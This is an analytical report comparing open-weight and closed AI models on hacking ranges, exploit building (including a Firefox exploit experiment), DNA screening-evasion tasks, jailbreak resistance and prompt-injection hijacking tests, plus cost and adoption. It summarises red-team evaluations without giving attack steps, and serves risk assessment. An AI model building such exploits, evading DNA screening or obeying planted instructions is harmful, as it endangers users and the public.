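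That range does separate both models from December's frontier. Kovacs (2026) had reported the week before, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed it. No one yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to do the same. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier in 2027. A lag of four to seven months would put that between April and July.

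AISI reports that the gap has broadly held since July, but openly available models have become more capable. K3.1 Pro matched a model from after the large jumps that closed models made in April, so open models have now made those jumps too. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, open-weight developers took at most about seven months to reach the level that prompted international warnings in the spring.

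The rise was already visible over the summer. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in June, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent in July, and GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent in August by Z.ai's own measurement. GLM-5.3 came out two months after its predecessor, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

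Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, Pogorelec reports. This was Irregular's best result so far from an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

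Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a more recent frontier model, Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that both models were strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting unrestricted rivals as dangerous, so outside evidence should count for more. But its finding is compatible with Epoch's lag of six to seven months. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 came close to the April frontier without reaching it, its lag should be measured from an earlier model.

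#### A test without a comparator

Epoch AI used the Firefox browser to test directly what a model can do to software that people use, which none of these lags measures. Mozilla publishes its security fixes before the updates that contain them reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on whether GLM-5.3 could exploit that delay. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer, using only information that was public when each version came out.

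GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest success took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

The $1,000 leaves out a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline environment to run it in. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to do some of this preparation. The team spent about as much on Google Chrome and never succeeded, though they don't regard this as strong evidence that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model would also fail.

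The experiment included no closed models, so it can't measure how far GLM-5.3 lags behind them. It measures the absolute hacking ability of an openly available model, which doesn't depend on how far ahead the closed frontier is. If OpenAI released a much better hacking model, the score gap would widen, but Firefox users would be no safer from GLM-5.3.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, goes further and argues that the arrival of nearly frontier-level open-weight models matters more than the closed frontier itself. Attackers can run such models where no provider sees them, and Saxe expects an underground market for hosting them. The closed frontier still matters, because it shows what is likely to be openly available within months and because defenders can use it in the meantime. A five-month lag does little for a company that takes a year to install updates,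 though a company that installs them in a week may need much less time. Open-weight models also help defenders, including those who can't get access to Mythos, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall.

### Whether the tests understate open-weight models

Some people who use open-weight models for security work think the official tests underrate them, and AISI partly agrees.

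Kimi K3 may have failed to finish some runs of "The Last Ones" because it ran out of tokens. It had 100 million per run, and the joint assessment doesn't report how many of its nine unfinished runs hit that limit. If most did, a larger allowance might have let K3 complete more attacks, though it would have made little difference if K3 was stuck long before the limit.

The scaffold may matter as much. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and might have gone further with software that helped it keep track of its work. If it had gone as far as Opus 4.6, its lag on the range would have been four months instead of almost seven. Hosting faults are also possible, because AISI ran the open-weight models through companies other than their developers.

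Attackers can also train the weights further, which the evaluators did not try. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards removed. Removing refusals would probably have made little difference to the exploit scores, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. Extra training on hacking might help considerably more, but none of these tests measures how much.

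The best evidence against the objection is in a footnote to AISI's July study. AISI repeated the short tasks with its full set of 96 and a limit of 50 million tokens, twenty times the original, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. If their scores rose, the closed models' scores rose too. A tight token limit therefore doesn't seem to explain the lag of four to five months on short tasks. This result doesn't apply to the range, where the objection is strongest.

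Weak elicitation always lowers the measured level of ability, but it lengthens the measured lag only if it holds back open-weight models more than closed ones. The Firefox experiment suggests how much effort can matter. The $1,000 in that experiment is roughly twenty times the cost of a full run on "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2, and an evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget might have concluded that Firefox was safe.

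The ranges also make the models look more dangerous than they are. "The Last Ones" has no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. "Doing Life" is more realistic: Faisal reports that it follows baseline security guidance and has antivirus software on every machine. But nobody monitors the network, and Martin quotes AISI's warning that success there doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

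The lack of defenders probably distorts the measured lag between models less than their measured level of ability, because every model faces the same undefended network. Adding defenders could still change the lag if closed models were better at avoiding notice, which doesn't raise scores on these ranges. There is no reason to expect that missing defenders overstate ability by as much as weak elicitation understates it, and the balance will differ between targets. On an unattended network, an attacker can keep trying until K3 succeeds. A good security team might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, but the attacker could then try the next company.

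## Biology, safeguards and reliability

Evaluators have measured the gap in hacking more thoroughly than in any other dangerous ability. There is less public evidence on biology, and it is harder to interpret because several of the strongest closed models refuse to do part of the test, which rarely happens in mathematics.

### Biology in the laboratory

AI models now do better than many specialists on written questions about laboratory work. UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology, and by 2025 the best model scored about 61 per cent. On questions about what has gone wrong in a biology experiment, the experts scored 44 per cent and the best model about 83 per cent. These results don't show how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, because AISI charted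 only the best score to date and did not name the models.

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI compared the model directly with three Chinese open-weight models and a version of its closed o3 that did not refuse requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). One test used multiple-choice questions about practical know-how. Another used 52 laboratory procedures that PhD scientists had written from their own work and that were not available online. The scientists introduced a mistake into each procedure and described the result, and the model had to identify the mistake.

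On the multiple-choice test, gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's revised R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. On the unpublished procedures, gpt-oss-120b beat the Chinese models by more than chance would explain. That fits the pattern of wider gaps on private tests, although OpenAI designed this test.

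OpenAI also gave a copy of gpt-oss-120b extra training to find out how good at biology it could become. The copy beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test but scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. o3 had been available since April, so the open-weight model was at least three and a half months behind on those other tests. On four outside tests, the copy averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese models didn't get this extra training, so these results probably understate what they could do.

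The best comparison from 2026 is *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. *ABC-Bench* gave eight models software tools and ran each ten times on three tasks. In Fragment Design, the model plans short pieces of DNA that a laboratory can buy and join together. In Screening Evasion, it tries to design DNA orders that would get past the checks synthesis companies use to catch dangerous sequences. In the third task, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. A computer grades the results and gives partial credit. The scores below are percentages and leave out refused attempts, except in the fourth column, which counts each refusal as zero.

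| Model | Fragment Design | Share refused | Fragment Design, refusals as zero | Screening Evasion | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 0 | 94 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 42 | Refused all | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 50 | 35 | Refused all | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 28 | 66 | Refused all | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71 | 52 | 34 | Refused at least 90% | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 0 | 96 | 39 | 51 |
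| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 76 | 0 | 76 | 57 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 75 | 1 | 74 | 44 | 73 |
| Human experts | 33 | – | – | 22 | 20 |

Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026. On Fragment Design, it scored well below Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, so it was at least eight months behind on that task. On Screening Evasion, it was slightly ahead of Sonnet 4 but far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the robot task, it equalled GPT-5.4, a newer closed model. A single lag estimate for biology would therefore depend mostly on which tasks the evaluator picked.

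Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only recent closed model that attempted Screening Evasion, the most dangerous of the three tasks. In hacking, CAISI and AISI avoided this problem by testing closed models with some or all safeguards switched off. Liu and colleagues had no such versions, so the size of the gap on Screening Evasion is largely unknown. No estimate of the lag in biology seems as well founded as AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking.

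Refusals also change how the models rank. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are better than Kimi K2.5 at Fragment Design, but a user who simply asks for help will get more of it, on average, from K2.5. Fragment Design is a routine skill in molecular biology, so these refusals also affect scientists with ordinary reasons for asking.

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The average, standard error and percentiles they publish for Fragment Design all fit one pattern, with seven of the twelve experts scoring zero, four scoring 75 per cent and one getting full marks. A model therefore only had to score above zero to beat the median expert. A one-point difference in score puts Qwen3.5 at the 92nd percentile of experts and Kimi K2.5 at the 58th. The experts also had to write code for work they would normally do with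 a design tool, and some of them made programming errors.

### Safeguards against misuse

A capability score also leaves out how readily a model helps with something harmful. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b included long written questions about creating biological threats, on which experts score about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its ability. A copy with extra training, which no longer refused, scored higher than the experts.

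CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in July 2026. It wrote 30 hacking requests, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which can run to 300 turns each.

GLM-5.2 probably responds more to how a request is worded than to what the work could be used for. Agreeing to the ten tasks was not clearly a mistake, since defenders build exploits too. But an attacker has no reason to announce a malicious purpose, so the result on the 30 requests is less reassuring than the result on the ten tasks. Both samples are small, and ten tasks without a refusal are consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 30 per cent.

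On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so the test measures willingness to help rather than how useful the help would be.

SaferAI, a non-profit, got a harsher result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The two evaluations are compatible if SaferAI's tasks were more like CAISI's ten exploit tasks than its 30 openly malicious requests.

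SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. For hacking, the comparison with Opus 4.7 must be based on incomplete results or another source. A closed model's lead is harder to measure when the model refuses tasks for safety reasons.

#### Why the score covers only the unmodified model

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' separate filters on, because the public gets them that way. It ran GLM-5.2 with no extra filters, because people who run the weights on their own computers get the model without any.

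That leaves only the refusals built into the weights, which users can remove. CAISI measured only what people could get by prompting, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily they could misuse the model. The refusal rates it measured are a fair guide to what happens when a careless or unskilled user asks for something harmful, but GLM-5.2's capability scores are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do with it.

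Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might last longer, because an attacker would have to teach the model what it had never learned. UK AISI found early evidence that this can work but called its effectiveness in practice unclear. Removing only some of the material seems to do little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss-120b, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that cut. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model was still strong at hacking.

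#### Closed models differ too

Closed models are not necessarily well protected. In the SecureBio tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused no tasks, not even the one that GPT-5.4 always refused. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some took much longer to find than others. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI also found that capability, measured by scores on the science test GPQA, accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The effort a developer puts into its defences seems to matter much more than capability.

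A capability index is a poor guide to safeguards, and it makes little sense to measure them as a lag in months, because a developer that is six months behind in mathematics will not necessarily have good safeguards six months later. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, may be an example, though the evidence comes from a competitor. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported in September 2026 that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards on.

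### Instructions planted by an attacker

Safeguards can also protect the user by stopping other people from hijacking an agent. For example, someone could send the user an email with instructions to forward private files, and an agent reading the email might obey them.

CAISI tests for hijacking in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It combined four harmful goals with three places to hide the instructions, and for each model used the best of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

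CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generated attacks tailored to each model, all with the same goal and hidden in the same place. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. From the first test alone, a buyer would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was as secure as a model can be. The second test is closer to what a serious attacker would do, although one goal and one hiding place are a narrow basis for ranking models.

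For open-weight models, these results are more useful than refusal rates. People who download a model to misuse it want to remove its refusals, but a company that downloads one to handle its email wants it to keep resisting hijacking, so the test result applies as long as the company uses the model unchanged. The company should rerun the test if it trains the model further on its own data.

### Reliability over many steps

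Most of the scores so far are averages over tasks or attempts. An average is a poor guide to work in which a single mistake spoils the result. If a job has n steps, each with the same independent chance p of success, the chance of finishing without a mistake is:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

This is why the two models compared earlier, which get 99 and 96 per cent of individual steps right, finish 82 and 44 per cent of twenty-step jobs. The weaker model scores 97 per cent as high as the stronger one on a single step, but only 54 per cent as high on the whole job. Its chance of finishing falls below half when a job reaches 17 steps, compared with 69 for the stronger model.

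Real steps are rarely independent, and models can correct some of their mistakes. If both models noticed half their errors and got one more try at those steps, they would finish about 90 and 66 per cent of jobs, a much smaller difference. Error messages helped when Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini run a real laboratory robot. The model's programs often failed at first, but it consistently fixed the problem in one try after seeing the error message, and all three experiments succeeded. A wrong dose in a medical summary produces no error message, so the simple formula may be more accurate for that kind of work.

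Two models can also have the same average score but differ in consistency. On a test of ten tasks, one model might always solve the same eight and never the other two, while a second solves each task 80 per cent of the time. Both average 80 per cent. But if a task counts only when the model solves it five times in a row, the first model still scores 80 per cent and the second scores about 33 per cent. If one success in five tries is enough, the second model scores almost 100 per cent.

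A hospital would prefer a model that always fails at the same tasks, because its staff can learn not to use it for them. An attacker who can easily try again would prefer one that sometimes succeeds at those tasks. Inconsistency can therefore make an open-weight model less useful for careful work without making it much less dangerous.

In the SecureBio results, consistency varied by model and by task. On the robot task, GPT-5.4 was no steadier than the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Both averaged 73 per cent, and their standard errors imply that individual runs typically varied by 35 to 40 points. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90 per cent and varied by only about 10 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks every time. Kimi K2.5 was much steadier on Fragment Design, where it varied by only about 6 points. Ten runs on one task are too few to show whether open-weight models are less consistent in general.

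Consistency matters a great deal in medicine and law, but there seems to be no good public comparison from 2025 or 2026 of how consistently open-weight and closed models answer the same questions in either field. There is even less evidence on national models, since none of the biology, safeguard or hijacking results above includes one. Researchers could usefully study consistency with existing questions by asking each one ten times in slightly different words, then reporting how many each model always gets right and how many of the wrong answers could cause serious harm.

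## Cost and performance in real work

A model six months behind the frontier can still be the better buy if it does the job for less. Evaluators can test this by fixing a level of success and comparing what each model costs to reach it. Without a fixed level, a cost comparison mostly shows that weaker models tend to be cheaper.

Each model should also run at its cheapest adequate setting. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro at maximum effort but lower at low effort, so a fair cost comparison would use a setting in between where the two score about the same. Published comparisons often test both models at maximum effort, which can make the stronger model look more expensive than it needs to be.

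### Tokens, attempts and solved tasks

Developers charge by the token. The cost of an attempt is the number of tokens a model uses multiplied by their price, and *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides this by the chance of success:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, so each solved task costs four times as much as an attempt. The gap between cost per attempt and cost per solved task is large on the simulated company network that AISI uses to test hacking. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but V4 Pro didn't get as far. A model that never completes the attack has an infinite cost per completed attack, however cheap its runs are.

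The formula leaves out the cost of checking each attempt. Suppose an open-weight model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a closed model costs $1 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Each solved task then costs $0.20 with the open model and $1.05 with the closed one. If checking each attempt takes $5 of someone's time, the costs rise to $10.20 and $6.32. The closed model is cheaper once a check costs more than 90 cents, which is about a minute of a professional's time.

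Token prices alone are a poor guide because models differ so much in how many tokens they use. Most of those tokens are reasoning that the user may never read. In the test runs that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) analysed, reasoning made up a median of 94.7 per cent of the spending on generated text. At Italy's central bank, Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, set token prices beside the cost of running Artificial Analysis' whole index, around the time of Kimi K3's release in July 2026:

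| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

GLM-5.2 has the lowest token prices, but the closed Grok 4.5 was cheaper to run. Opus 4.8 has a lower output price than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost more to run. *The Price of Thinking* (Chen et al., 2026) found such reversals in roughly a third of 336 comparisons.

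Kimi K3 scored about as high as Opus 4.8, so their costs can be compared at nearly equal performance. K3's tokens cost 40 per cent less, but it used a lot of them, so the whole index cost 35 per cent less to run. K3 was also the slowest of the six, at 33 tokens a second against 58 for Opus 4.8.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro against two reference models

In May 2026 CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. Two months later AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. In both cases the evaluator had found the two models similar in ability.

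The choice of reference model explains much of the difference. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. One objection is that this filter removes the expensive models, so the result can't show what a company would save by moving from Claude Opus to V4 Pro. The filter could also exclude a model that costs more per token but needs fewer tokens.

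I think CAISI's choice is defensible for a buyer with no existing supplier, who should compare V4 Pro with the cheapest adequate alternative. AISI's comparison is more useful to someone who already pays for Opus. But AISI counted only tasks that both models solved every time, which are probably the easier ones, and a small closed model might have solved many of them for much less than $12.50. On the same basis, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, a far smaller ratio of 2.5.

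CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money spent on failures. Each model solved about 32 per cent of the hacking puzzles, so the cost comparison for that test left out at least two thirds of them. CAISI excluded PortBench because the comparison method couldn't handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

#### What the advertised price includes

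CAISI used DeepSeek's list price of $3.48 per million output tokens. According to Hexaware, an IT services company, DeepSeek was selling V4 Pro at a 75 per cent discount until the end of May. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reports that DeepSeek later made a 75 per cent discount permanent. If the discount covered every kind of token, V4 Pro would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks, and on the benchmark where it compared worst, it would have been 65 per cent cheaper instead of 41 per cent more expensive.

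AISI's figures must include some such reduction. DeepSeek's lowest list price, for text the service has already stored, is $0.0145 per million tokens. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost $1.45, more than AISI's estimate of $1.19 for a whole run.

The cost of running an agent depends heavily on whether the service caches, or stores, repeated text, because most of an agent's input is repeated. Consider a job with 1 million tokens of new input, 14 million of repeated input and 400,000 of output. At the list prices CAISI used, it costs $3.34 with V4 Pro and $3.60 with GPT-5.4 mini if both services cache the repeated text. Without caching, V4 Pro becomes the more expensive model, at $27.49 compared with $13.05 for GPT-5.4 mini.

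None of these prices is the cost of the computing. A closed developer's price may include a large profit margin, and an open-weight developer may sell at a loss to win customers. The Next Web notes that DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion, which would allow it to do this. AISI, which used outside hosts for the open-weight models, warns that real computing costs may differ from its figures. So the ratio of 45 doesn't mean V4 Pro needs one forty-fifth as much computing.

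A buyer using an open-weight model can look for a host with a better price. But Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that companies hosting the same model in late 2025 differed in speed and reliability as well as price. A benchmark score obtained through one host may therefore not hold at the cheapest one.

Prices also change faster than anyone can repeat the tests. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance, the opposite of its later result. Prices were even less stable in the summer of 2026. DeepSeek released a new V4 Flash, a smaller model, on 31 July, and OODA Loop relayed a research firm's finding that it was more than 100 times cheaper to run than Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* compares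 V4 Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored almost the same on Artificial Analysis' index (51 to V4 Flash's 50), and puts the cost per task at $0.03 for V4 Flash and $0.05 for Luna. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). At the old price Luna would have cost about $0.25 per task, or about eight times as much as V4 Flash.

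### Costs on practical tasks

Several studies from 2026 measured both cost and success on tasks closer to ordinary work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) tested models on real command-line tasks, and all of them passed between 49 and 62.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were competitive with closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open-weight models were four to eight times cheaper per task passed.

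*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) gave 24 models 690 office tasks and also counted harmful side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person. The most capable model was closed and failed one task in forty. The cheapest capable model was a Chinese open-weight one. Small closed models did worst. GPT-5.4 nano completed 49 per cent of the tasks, while an open-weight Qwen model completed more and cost less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar pattern on science questions, where open-weight models were the best value at low and medium cost and closed models made the fewest errors.

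Limits on a test can hide such savings or create them. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) had models write rules for detecting cyberattacks. The benchmark normally stops a model after 70 messages, which cuts some models off before they finish. With enough turns, GLM-5.3-flash matched the strongest closed models for less than a tenth of their cost. Each model tried each of the 50 tasks once, so the saving is much better established than the exact order of the scores.

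A very low bill can also be a sign that a model did less. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, found that GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task and a GLM model cost $0.055, a ratio of about 150. The models it classed as investigating at length cost $1.97 per task on average, compared with $0.18 for those that answered prematurely and $0.15 for those that stopped early. For somebody who needs a thorough investigation, not all of that difference is a saving.

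### Lambert's argument about robustness

Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, thinks a single figure for the gap hides which abilities it covers. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that an average can conceal one test on which a model did dramatically worse, and has therefore argued against averaging Olmo's results at all.

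Lambert estimates that benchmarks shift focus every 12 to 18 months, and that they have moved from chat and mathematics to complex coding and agents. Developers of closed models are now pushing into accounting, law and healthcare, where training data are harder to get than public code. Open-weight models could therefore stay the same few months behind on an index of familiar tasks while falling further behind on new ones. Lambert admits that there is very little evidence about these newer fields.

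The other half of the argument is that closed models are more robust than open-weight models with similar scores. Lambert finds that, in everyday use, open-weight models handle long inputs less well and agents built on them have to be restarted more often. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that closed models will dominate as assistants to people who constantly bring new problems, while open-weight models will increasingly do repetitive, automated work.

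Lambert calls himself an advocate of open models, so this view is inconvenient for him. But it rests largely on personal experience, and a claim about "hard-to-measure qualities" is difficult to refute. Some of what users notice may come from the software around Claude or GPT rather than from the model. Closed models can also have misleadingly high scores. Lambert cites Gemini 3, which had excellent benchmark results but was hardly used for agents.

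*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) offers a partial test. Models must operate a computer through its screen, and the best open-weight model scored 55.1 per cent, although open-weight models score above 80 per cent on the older OSWorld. Open-weight models did worst on unfamiliar versions of Linux and unfamiliar graphical interfaces, as Lambert would expect, but best on rarely used applications, which are also unfamiliar. Closed models generally scored higher. The new test is harder for all models, so the fall of 25 points is evidence that open-weight models are less robust only to the extent that closed models fell by less.

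However, there is good evidence that open-weight models now do a lot of paid work. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue, whereas almost nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the American telecoms company AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70 per cent within a year. The dating app Tinder had expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it has begun sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models. These examples are compatible with Lambert's prediction if the work is repetitive, as much of AT&T's probably is, given that it uses 45 billion tokens a day.

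### What use can show

Measures of use disagree as much as benchmarks do, partly because they count different things. Vercel runs a gateway, a service that passes requests from customers' software to models from many developers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) put open-weight models' share of tokens at 11 per cent in April and 29 per cent in June, on less than 4 per cent of spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that by August they had 56 per cent of tokens and 14 per cent of estimated spending. At those shares, customers paid on average nearly eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

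Token share therefore overstates how much customers value open-weight models, and it is also higher for models that write at length. Spending share understates the importance of cheaper models, since a model that did the same work for a tenth of the price would look a tenth as important.

Usage figures also depend on which requests are sampled. Tunguz, an investor, notes that figures from OpenRouter, another gateway, miss the requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026), written by an employee of an open-weight developer, says that three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open-weight models were still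 far from the norm in large companies, but their use may be growing quickly. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that their share of tokens on the platform of the data company Databricks rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November.

Growth this fast is hard to explain by capability alone. V4 Flash, released between Vercel's June and August figures, scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' index, up from its predecessor's 40, but it was also extremely cheap. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that models that were 10 per cent cheaper had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, and concluded that price hardly matters. That comparison can't separate price from quality. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which would hide the effect of price even if customers cared about it a great deal.

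Companies also choose models for reasons other than cost and performance. Kulp reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries, and that one software company likes them partly because a closed developer might launch a rival product. But Willison quotes Lambert as saying that many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek models, even on their own machines, because the models come from China. Taboga adds the cost of switching, trust in a supplier, and products that come bundled with a model. Limited capacity can also be an obstacle. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted it.

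Heavy use of a model shows that it is good enough for some work at its price, but low usage reveals very little about what it can do. Usage is most informative when a customer moves a particular task to another model and checks the results. AT&T says it moves work to an open model when accuracy doesn't noticeably fall, which is a comparison at equal performance, though AT&T decides what counts as noticeable. A company could learn more by sending a random tenth of its requests to an open-weight model without telling the staff who use the answers, then measuring how many answers they accept, how long they spend on corrections and what each accepted answer costs.

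## National programmes and the 95 per cent target

A government that pays for a new model has to decide in advance what would count as success. On 20 June 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT invited teams to apply to its Independent AI Foundation Model project. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* reported that each team should aim for at least 95 per cent of the performance of global models released within the past six months. The ministry planned to choose up to five teams, evaluate them every six months, drop some each time and give the rest more computing power.

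### What the target left open

Press accounts of the call give the percentage and the six months, but no list of comparison models, no tests and no formula. Other versions of the aim are less specific. ACerS Bulletin, a ceramics industry magazine, quotes it as "≥95% performance against leading global models", without the six months. The Ministry of Science and ICT's April 2026 call for training data, *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트」 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(1차) 공고문(재공고)* (2026), refers only to a "global-level" model.

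The 95 per cent target could be measured against the best model released in the previous six months, the average of several leading models from that period, or any one of them. In mid-August 2026, the six-month window included Claude Fable 5, which had scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' main index in June, and GPT-5.4, which scored about 51. A Korean model would have needed 57 points to reach 95 per cent of the first score and about 48 to reach 95 per cent of the second. A model with 50 points would therefore have missed the target if it was measured against the best model, but met it if any leading model counted.

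When the project began, the target looked close. A slide by Kim (2025), a director at South Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA), gives LG's EXAONE 4.0 a score of 64 and the leader, xAI's Grok 4, a score of 73. LG was therefore at 88 per cent of the leader's score before the project had produced anything. Claude Opus 4 also scored 64, so it would have missed the target too.

### The first round

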